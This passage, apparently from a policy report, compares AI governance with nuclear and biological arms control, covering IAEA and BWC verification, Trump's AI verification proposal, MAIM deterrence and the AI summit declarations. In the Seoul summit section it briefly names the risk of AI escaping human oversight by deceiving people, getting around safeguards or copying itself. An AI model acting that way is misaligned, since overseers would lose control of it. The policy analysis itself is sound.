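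Accounting also cannot detect material that a government never declared. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors who regularly visited its declared sites, and the IAEA learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency responded with an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it and lets them swab surfaces for traces of secret nuclear work.

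The checks worked better in North Korea. Samples taken in 1992 showed that its account of how much plutonium it had extracted was false. But the government refused inspectors access to two suspect sites, left the IAEA in 1994 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish anyone. In 2019 its director general complained that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology had made it hard to keep up with inspections, according to Quartz.

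### What an AI inspector would count

An AI inspector could count advanced chips, measure a data centre's electricity use or estimate training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Each might indicate a project's scale, but none has a fixed threshold like eight kilograms. OpenAI wrote in its post that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year. A threshold that caught only the most dangerous projects in one year could therefore miss equally dangerous ones later.

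Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so governments have some hope of tracking them. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz discusses, argues that if inspectors focused on chips, their task might be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already handled. But chips may not stay scarce. In the 1940s the United States secretly tried to monopolise high-grade uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, was badly mistaken in thinking that the Soviet Union could not quickly exploit its poorer ore without a revolution in extraction. Chips are scarce because of an industrial lead that China is working hard to overcome.

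Large data centres are easy to see because they need enormous amounts of power and cooling, and satellites can photograph them under construction. It is much harder to tell what the computers inside are doing. Uranium enrichment can leave dust that reveals a secret plant long after the work has stopped, but AI chips are not radioactive and leave no equivalent trace.

Distinguishing civilian from military use is a bigger difficulty. Most power reactors run on uranium containing 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent, so an inspector with the right instrument can tell the two apart. But the same AI model may write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in a power grid. Some researchers want engineers to make permitted and prohibited systems easier to distinguish, as negotiators did with missiles in the Cold War, but nobody has shown how to do this for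 a general-purpose model.

The nuclear method does not work for AI models because they can be copied. If someone steals eight kilograms of plutonium, the store is eight kilograms short, but a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. An AI agency would have to prevent the weights from being stolen, and it could not recall a model that a company had already released for anyone to download.

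Private ownership is less of an obstacle to international oversight of AI than it seems. Companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, and Zaidi and Dafoe count this as an important difference. Yet the IAEA already inspects privately owned reactors, because their governments have accepted safeguards on the companies' behalf. Governments could accept inspections of AI companies in the same way under a treaty, although they would need much more technical expertise to check what the companies told them.

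The comparison also leaves out the politics of 1945. Governments could not agree even after everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima. The worst dangers of AI are still partly theoretical, so leaders have less reason to accept the intrusion of inspections.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If inspections are too hard, governments might rely on fear of each other instead. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

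Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the fear that a country with superintelligence could dominate all the others. A rival that saw such a project nearing success would try to stop it. It might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training, then attack power supplies and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Each government knows this, which should deter it from openly bidding for dominance. They thought this already described the world fairly well, and wanted governments to make the situation more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and building data centres away from cities.

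Critics at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, objected that MAIM is a poor match for nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so its rival can avoid retaliation by not attacking. Under MAIM, a government must attack first, based on a guess about what its rival's AI will soon be able to do. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in August 2025 that the guess would often be wrong. A government might miss a breakthrough that needed few chips, or mistake ordinary research for a bid for superintelligence and start a war.

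Later that month, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never required perfect information. They argued that a large AI project employs many people and is hard to hide from a capable spy agency, and that governments could also agree on a warning sign, such as handing AI research over entirely to AI systems. They added that the alternatives, an unrestrained race or a treaty that nobody can verify, are worse.

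Their answer is persuasive about spying on the United States, whose AI companies have many employees and imperfect security, but weaker on what a government would do with the information. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how American generals, journalists and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell considered threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Washington held back partly because it knew little about the Soviet programme, and one war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. Credible news of Soviet progress might have pushed Washington towards war. If so, better intelligence about a rival's AI could make an attack more likely, unless the rival had already given up the project for fear of being attacked.

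### Nuclear arms control in 2026

Nuclear arms control has itself been deteriorating. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It was the last nuclear treaty between the two countries, Kang noted in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Moscow had proposed extending the treaty, but Trump did not respond, according to Daily Excelsior's *China-Russia Joint Declaration*.

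Trump wants a replacement that includes China. The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Beijing says the other two must cut their arsenals substantially before it will accept limits. This resembles the Soviet objection in 1946, and Beijing would probably object in the same way to a cap on AI that left China behind.

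The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the APEC gathering. Trump's stated goal was denuclearisation, according to Lotz's *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (2026). The presidents agreed on a single text, which Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full. It repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It gives no date, names no office and sets no limit on any weapon. Xi had proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers, Kang reports, but the text does not include one.

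Putin said afterwards that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Wang Yi promised that officials would keep coordinating, which could give the dialogue some substance if they set a date for it.

The declaration does not mention AI. Its other points concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of officials from international courts. It also omits human control of nuclear launch, although Xi had agreed on that with Biden in 2024. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed AI and agreed that guardrails were good, but that was in their separate meeting.

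## The biological weapons comparison and Trump's 2025 verification proposal

The Shenzhen declaration left out AI, but fourteen months earlier Trump had proposed using AI to enforce an arms control treaty. On 23 September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans germ weapons, by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He blamed the COVID-19 pandemic, whose origin is still disputed, on "reckless experiments overseas", and said many countries were still doing dangerous research on man-made pathogens.

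Unlike Sunak and Altman, who wanted governments to oversee AI, Trump wanted to use AI to help governments oversee one another. His proposal would have placed no limits on AI.

The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), from a blog on biological and chemical disarmament, compares the transcript with the video and concludes that Trump read the proposal from a script. He improvised remarks on nuclear weapons and on AI, which he said could be "one of the great things ever" but also dangerous. He did not improvise about verification. CFR's *Trump Addresses UN General Assembly* noted that this was the only point in the speech where he asked other countries to join a common effort, and that he gave no details. The Trench also repeats a rumour that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had pressed for the passage late in the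 drafting. The rumour would explain the lack of detail, but nobody has confirmed it.

### A ban without inspectors

The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It has 189 parties (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, and to destroy any weapons they already have. The UN summary in NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025) also lists use as prohibited. Strictly, the ban on use comes from the 1925 Geneva Protocol, but the BWC's parties have since agreed that their convention covers it too.

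Lawyers call the test of peaceful justification the general purpose criterion. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but it breaks the treaty if it grows far more than any vaccine maker could need. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the criterion extends the ban to pathogens nobody has discovered yet. It would therefore cover a virus designed with AI. This breadth also means an inspector has to judge what people intend. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025) adds that a modern "weapon" may be a series of steps involving data, design software and laboratory work, with no single object to find.

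The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspectors, partly because the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory and partly because the United States did not think it was giving up much. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers considered them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. After signing the treaty, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

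In the 1990s the parties tried to add a verification protocol. The draft would have required governments to declare relevant facilities and accept visits and investigations by a new international organisation. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. Its negotiator argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would endanger American defence secrets and companies' confidential information. Both objections could be true, because inspectors might learn an honest drug company's secrets but miss a weapons laboratory that a government had not declared.

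*For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that discussion of verification has largely stalled since then, and that some specialists now believe true verification may be impossible.

### The working group in 2026

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its seven topics include scientific developments, help for countries under biological attack, and compliance and verification. It works by consensus, so any delegation can block its report.

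The group missed its first target when its December 2025 session ended without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting*, 2025). The parties' annual meeting, scheduled for three days, then opened and closed on the same day because Russia objected to the procedure (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025).

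By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But no paragraph counts unless they accept the whole document. One of the hardest disputes is over trade. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others defend their right to refuse sales that might help someone make a weapon, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

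The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". An agreement would bring new bodies for scientific advice and cooperation, but on verification it would bring only another working group, which a conference in 2027 would have to create.

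American diplomats have been cautious about even that. In February they asked that the new group consider verifying compliance with only the convention's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy existing ones. This would focus on what matters most, but many delegations wanted a wider scope. In August the Americans questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Other delegations have argued since 2022 that no voluntary verification system can work.

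### What became of the proposal

The public heard nothing more about the proposal for over two months after the speech. The Trench found that neither the White House nor the State Department had published a plan. The United States submitted no working paper on the proposal to the December 2025 meetings. When the working group's August 2026 session opened, the only paper before it was one from Iran about attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

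Washington promoted the idea at lunchtime events instead. The flyer for the first, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of how AI could help with "implementation, verification, and enforcement". Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, travelled to Geneva to speak on 15 December. His visit was a sign of some seriousness, since one attendee, writing in The Trench, could recall only three comparable visits in 29 years of going to BWC meetings.

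DiNanno suggested that AI could flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, help investigators trace an attack and screen orders for synthetic DNA. It could also help the BWC's parties complete the annual reports on their laboratories that they exchange as a confidence-building measure. He was vague about verification. He said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not mention AI when he returned to the subject in his last paragraph. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would test such a system and maintain confidence in it, the speakers avoided the question.

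The State Department held a second event, with speakers from industry, in February 2026. The administration made its firmest promise the following month, when DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told a Senate committee that the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation was trying to make the system a reality "not sometime in the distant future, but in the very near term".

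By August the timetable looked longer. UNODA's programme for a joint American and German event on 19 August described practical uses of AI in the near term and other opportunities that would have to wait until the models were "more mature" and more data was available. The description did not mention verification.

The United States gave UNODA money to plan how to help a country attacked with biological weapons, but UNODA's programme for the August session mentions no contribution towards AI verification. American agencies could be paying for such work themselves, though the White House has few specialists to direct it. UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the White House had about 30 people working on biosecurity at the end of Biden's term. It now relies on a handful, including a part-time RAND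 employee and a junior research fellow without access to classified information.

Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, called the initiative "brilliant" within two days of the speech, according to TASS's *US President Trump's initiative to halt bioweapons development 'is brilliant'*. Antonov, reporting for Reuters, quoted him as saying that Russia was ready to take part and that it would be good to "somehow formalise it" internationally. This praise did not commit Russia to anything, and less than three months later its objections kept the parties from discussing anything of substance at their annual meeting. Russia has also spent years spreading disinformation about biological laboratories in Ukraine, as Fluegel points out, so it may have had its own targets for verification in mind.

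Neither The Trench nor CBW Events' reports from the August session mention a Chinese reply to Trump, but they were not collecting governments' reactions, so Beijing may have replied elsewhere. China has long favoured a legally binding protocol, which is more than Washington has offered. In October 2026, China, Russia and 16 other countries asked António Guterres to review the UN's procedure for investigating alleged chemical or biological attacks, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). That procedure covers the use of weapons, not their secret production, and the request did not mention AI.

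Judged by the five questions, Trump's proposal has not gone beyond a speech. No two governments have published a shared text, and nobody has accepted a specific duty. A bureau is responsible for the work, but the work has no date beyond "the very near term." There is no commitment that anyone could check for compliance. The only follow-up has been some lunchtime panels and testimony.

Fluegel thought diplomats should worry less about the details and treat the speech as an opening from a president who is usually hostile to international bodies. They could ask him to supply American AI tools to poorer countries for medical research and for their annual reports. This was sensible advice, and DiNanno made some similar proposals later that month. But the United States' interest in AI has not made its position in the verification negotiations more generous.

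### What AI could detect

AI could help inspectors by processing far more material than people can read and flagging inconsistencies in it. Fluegel reports that specialists disagree about how useful this would be, but that none expects AI alone to close the gap in the convention. Four kinds of data look most promising for this.

| Data | Possible warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
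| Trade records | Purchases of fermenters or growth medium far beyond known needs | A new vaccine factory |
| Scientific publications | Experts on a dangerous germ suddenly stop publishing | They have joined a company that keeps its results private |
| Satellite images | A new laboratory with heavy security and unusual ventilation | A hospital laboratory for dangerous natural diseases |
| Disease surveillance | An outbreak in an odd place or season | A natural outbreak, or better testing |

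Trade records helped expose Iraq's programme in the 1990s. UN inspectors learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria. Its hospitals could have used only a tiny part of that. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons agents.

In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The government blamed bad meat. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues used disease records to show that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

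Software might have spotted both patterns sooner, but it would not have given either group access to the evidence. The inspectors in Iraq had powers that the Security Council imposed after a war, and Meselson's team could interview the victims' families only because the Soviet Union had collapsed. The data would also need to cover more than human illness. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must deal with threats to agriculture and materiel as well as AI-enabled risks.

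Dual use is the deeper problem, because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon, and the two activities may look identical until very late. AI could flag for an inspector that a factory has more fermenters than it seems to need, but it could not determine from a shipping record or a photograph what the owners intend to do with them.

### Why most alarms would be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 sites around the world have equipment suitable for making biological weapons, and that 10 of them hide weapons work. An AI system flags 90 per cent of those 10 and 1 per cent of the rest.

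| | Sites | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding weapons work | 10 | 9 |
| Innocent | 9,990 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 109 |

About 92 per cent of the alarms are false, and the system misses one guilty site. It would have to flag fewer than one innocent site in a thousand for even half its alarms to be right.

A second check that was just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes would reduce the 109 alarms to about eight real violations and one false alarm. But a second AI system reading the same records would probably make many of the same mistakes, because both would flag an unusual vaccine factory. The obvious independent check is a visit, and the BWC gives nobody the right to make one. AI verification therefore needs something like the inspections that the United States rejected in 2001.

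The hypothetical accuracy figure is also optimistic. Investigators know of very few real violations, so engineers would have little to train a detector on and no good way to measure how often it was right. Governments that cheat would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

False accusations can do great harm. In February 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American investigators later concluded that the trailers found after the invasion were almost certainly for filling weather balloons with hydrogen. That mistake did not involve AI, but a government looking for a reason to act could use an alarm from an AI verification system in the same way.

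A system "that everyone can trust" would be hard to build when the parties distrust one another. Beijing would be unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American model that Chinese scientists could not examine. If Washington let them examine the model, they might learn how to evade it.

### Biology as a model for governing AI

People who hope that AI researchers will restrain themselves often cite the Asilomar conference of February 1975. Biologists had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might create a dangerous microbe by accident. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, called for a voluntary pause in certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the next year. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its risks, but that researchers should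 not yet attempt the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this advice into rules for the laboratories it funded.

The scientists acted before anyone had been hurt, and their field flourished afterwards. In 2017 AI researchers met at the same place and endorsed 23 principles, including one against cutting corners on safety to compete. These principles had much less effect than the 1975 rules. In 1975 a public agency paid for much of the research and could withdraw its money from anyone who ignored the rules, whereas the leading AI companies have private investors who want them to go faster.

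Asilomar also dealt with accidents rather than deliberate weapons. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was beginning to use the new genetics in its secret weapons programme, which a voluntary code for scientists could not stop.

The BWC's general purpose criterion is a better idea for AI negotiators to borrow. A rule against certain purposes does not go out of date when chips improve, as a limit on training compute might. But purposes are as hard to verify in a data centre as in a vaccine factory. The politics were also easier in 1972, because the United States had already given up the weapons it was agreeing to ban, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing thinks it could do without frontier AI.

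CBW Events points out that biological weapons never became widespread, though many commentators had feared they would, and gives the BWC much of the credit. A ban without inspectors can make a weapon shameful and discourage governments that are only mildly interested in it, but the Soviet case suggests that it will not stop a determined one.

Rivals have a stronger reason to cooperate against terrorists, who threaten both sides. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo building in 1993 without killing anyone, and two years later killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the city's underground. In 2004 the United States, China and Russia voted for a Security Council resolution that requires every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from such groups. Each government has to police its own territory, so none has to let a rival inspect its military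 laboratories. The talk in 2026 of a US–China "protocol" on AI and non-state actors follows the same logic.

AI may make that threat worse. On 20 August 2026, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory were due to jointly brief the BWC's parties on what their systems could and could not do. A month later, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* urged the two presidents to start work on AI and biological weapons. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) describes calls for an international agreement on the subject as "disconnected from reality".

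His scepticism is justified for any treaty that depends on verification. It is less convincing for steps governments can take at home, such as requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA or to test AI models for dangerous biological knowledge before release. These steps protect the country that takes them even if others do nothing, although a terrorist could still order DNA from wherever the rules are weakest.

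Rival countries that fear the same danger sometimes disagree even on modest steps. Chinese and American universities worked together on the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct to help scientists prevent the misuse of biology. At the August session, China wanted the working group's report to "acknowledge" the guidelines, and the United States proposed deleting the sentence.

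## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

China and the United States have both signed the declarations from two AI summits, though in August 2026 they could not agree to acknowledge a voluntary code for biologists. At Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, they and 26 other countries warned of catastrophic harm from AI. The declaration they signed with 88 other countries in New Delhi in February 2026 does not contain the word "risk".

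Two more summits took place between Bletchley Park and New Delhi. China signed neither of the main texts from Seoul in May 2024, and the United States refused to sign the one from Paris in February 2025. All the summit texts are political commitments.

### How the wording changed

| Text | Who signed | United States | China | Severe risks named | What the signatories undertook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
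| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Yes | Yes | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or problems of control | To support a research network, develop their own policies and meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration by leaders, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | None; only a "broad range of risks" | To support safety institutes and promote cooperation between them |
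| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | To identify risk thresholds, with the aim of having proposals before Paris |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | None; only risks to reliable information | To keep working on those risks and on transparency |
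| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | None | Nothing specific; it takes note of voluntary schemes |

Rishi Sunak invited China to Bletchley despite objections from members of his own party. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) expressed most concern about frontier AI. It warned of deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said these dangers were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what the models could do.

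They promised much less than this language might suggest. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times, and each government could choose its own policies. The only promise with a date was to meet again in 2024, which they did.

In Seoul, the leaders' *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) described danger in general terms. The next day, the ministers' *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024) was much more precise and described two kinds of severe risk. A model might give terrorists meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission.

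The ministers also planned to work with companies and scholars to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This was the most specific promise in any of the five texts, because it included a task and a rough date. Chinese delegates attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had also signed at Bletchley, were not among the signatories either.

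The Paris text, in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan to propose them. Its short passage on safety praises the two earlier summits and "notes" the voluntary commitments made there. The rest is mostly about access for poorer countries, jobs, open models and energy use, which governments had not discussed at an AI summit before. The Canadian list has 58 countries, but Climate Action counted 61. Some countries may have signed late, since Emmanuel Macron said they could still sign in the hours after the summit.

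By the New Delhi summit, the words "safety", "frontier" and "risk" had disappeared from the declaration. In the official text (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026), the passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI says only that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the declaration included no concrete commitments. Russia and Ukraine both signed it, as did Iran and Israel.

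A longer list of signatories usually leads to weaker wording, but that cannot be the only reason the wording weakened. The Bletchley group included China and was larger than the group that signed the ministers' text in Seoul, yet it still agreed on the word "catastrophic". The later hosts also had different priorities. France wanted investment and India wanted access to AI for developing countries, while the new American government did not want to talk about safety at all.

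### The refusals at Paris

Vice President JD Vance addressed the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

Vance argued that heavy regulation would kill a promising industry and protect established companies from new competitors. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes his objection to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology firms. He also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, clearly meaning China. DW reported him as saying that buying it meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

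China was trying to win over the same audience. Its vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, told the summit that Beijing wanted to help set global rules for AI, according to *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). After Vance had left, Macron defended regulation as a source of trust in his closing speech.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomed the speech as a break with summits where campaigners had tried to slow or pause AI. But the Bletchley signatories had called for a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and none of the summit texts proposed a pause. Vance's complaint applied much better to the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, than to the statement his government declined to sign.

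Law Gazette noted that the United States gave no official reason for refusing. It probably objected to the passages that supported a new UN dialogue on AI governance and mentioned sustainability and gender equality. A year later, the head of the White House science office criticised that UN dialogue by name and dismissed climate and equity as "risk-focused obsessions".

Britain explained its position in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. Twycross (2025), a culture minister, wrote that the government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it was not objecting to those subjects in general.

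Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. "This isn't about the US," a spokesperson said, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Some people doubted the denial because of the order of events. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reports that American objections were already public when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said Britain was still negotiating. News of the British refusal came a day later. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the decision partly because it would preserve opportunities to work with American partners.

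Some evidence supports the security explanation. The Paris text barely mentions national security, and three days after the summit Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But in 2026 Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less on global governance and national security. If those gaps were enough to justify refusing to sign in Paris, they should have justified refusing in New Delhi. The United States also signed in New Delhi, so its position probably had some influence on Britain's decision in Paris.

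### Why Washington and Beijing both signed in New Delhi

The American delegation was no more cooperative in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He welcomed the summits' move from "safety" to "action" and then "impact", but suspected that the new names were little more than "cosmetic". He told other governments not to join international efforts that were "purely symbolic".

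His government then endorsed a non-binding declaration. Brookings called the endorsement noteworthy after the refusal in Paris and the administration's withdrawal from several international organisations. Much of the change came from the text, which left American negotiators little to object to. It refers to national sovereignty, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies "that enable innovation", and it does not mention the UN dialogue or gender equality.

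The Americans also wanted to sell their AI abroad, and Kratsios used most of his speech to promote exports. He announced new financing programmes for developing countries, a scheme to bring foreign companies into American-led systems, and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers to help governments use AI. Refusing to sign a harmless text would have made it harder to win over the host, a huge potential customer.

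China's reasons were probably similar. The declaration calls for affordable access to AI and is favorable to open-source applications. This fits what Xi Jinping had told Asia-Pacific leaders three months earlier and suits Chinese companies that release open-source models. The declaration also makes no demands of Chinese laboratories. The two governments could both sign it while competing to supply the countries it was meant to help.

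### What outlasted the speeches

The summits also produced a scientific report, a network of government laboratories and a set of company promises. These have lasted better than the declarations, although none of them has the full support of both the American and Chinese governments.

After Bletchley, the British government told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, would lead a report on the state of the science. This became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Participating governments each nominate an expert to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in, so the report can appear much faster than the UN climate panel's assessments. But a government can back the report without accepting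 anything in it.

About 30 governments, including those of Britain, China and India, supported the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, as did the EU. The United States took part in the 2025 edition but declined to back this one. Diplomats have made little use of the report. Each full edition came out within weeks of a summit, but neither the Paris nor the New Delhi summit text mentions it.

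Britain set up the first government AI safety institute in 2023 to test models and study their dangers. In Seoul the next year, the governments agreed to link such institutes in a network, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported. The network began with the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), which the leaders attached to their declaration. The network first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

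In one of its early exercises, several institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Governments would need to solve that problem before they could rely on one another's tests, let alone use them to check compliance with an agreement.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped "safety", a word the Trump administration dislikes, and probably made it easier for the Americans to stay. The American institute had already become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A group of Chinese institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025, but China remains outside the network.

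Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a policy before the Paris summit explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds.

Britain and South Korea announced the commitments, and the leaders in Seoul only "noted" them. Most of the signatories were American, but the Chinese company Zhipu was among the first sixteen. About a dozen companies had published policies by the end of 2025, some after the deadline. No government agency checks whether the companies comply, and each company sets its own thresholds, which the Seoul ministers had hoped to work out together.

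The companies made new promises in New Delhi, but on different subjects. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes a commitment to share data on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs. Labour ministries could find this data useful, but it would not show whether a model was safe to release.

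### Did the summits achieve anything?

The missing thresholds are the best evidence for the sceptics. Ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, recognised a danger, agreed on a next step and gave themselves nine months to take it. The next summit's text did not mention the subject, and no government had to explain why. The summits had no permanent staff to track earlier promises, and each new host could choose its own priorities.

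Defenders of the summits can point out that no government had a specialised institute for testing frontier models before Bletchley, and that many now do. The company policies have also had some effect on the law. California passed a law in 2025 requiring the largest developers to publish such safety policies, and the EU asks for something similar in its code of practice for advanced models. Some companies were already writing these policies before Seoul, so the summits do not deserve all the credit, but the summits gave slower companies a deadline and a public list to appear on.

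The defence is persuasive for countries that are already friendly, but much weaker for the United States and China. In 2026 China backed the scientific report without the United States, while the United States belonged to the testing network without China. The summits therefore left the two governments without a shared account of the evidence or regular contact between their testers. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it would not help either of them deal with an accident.

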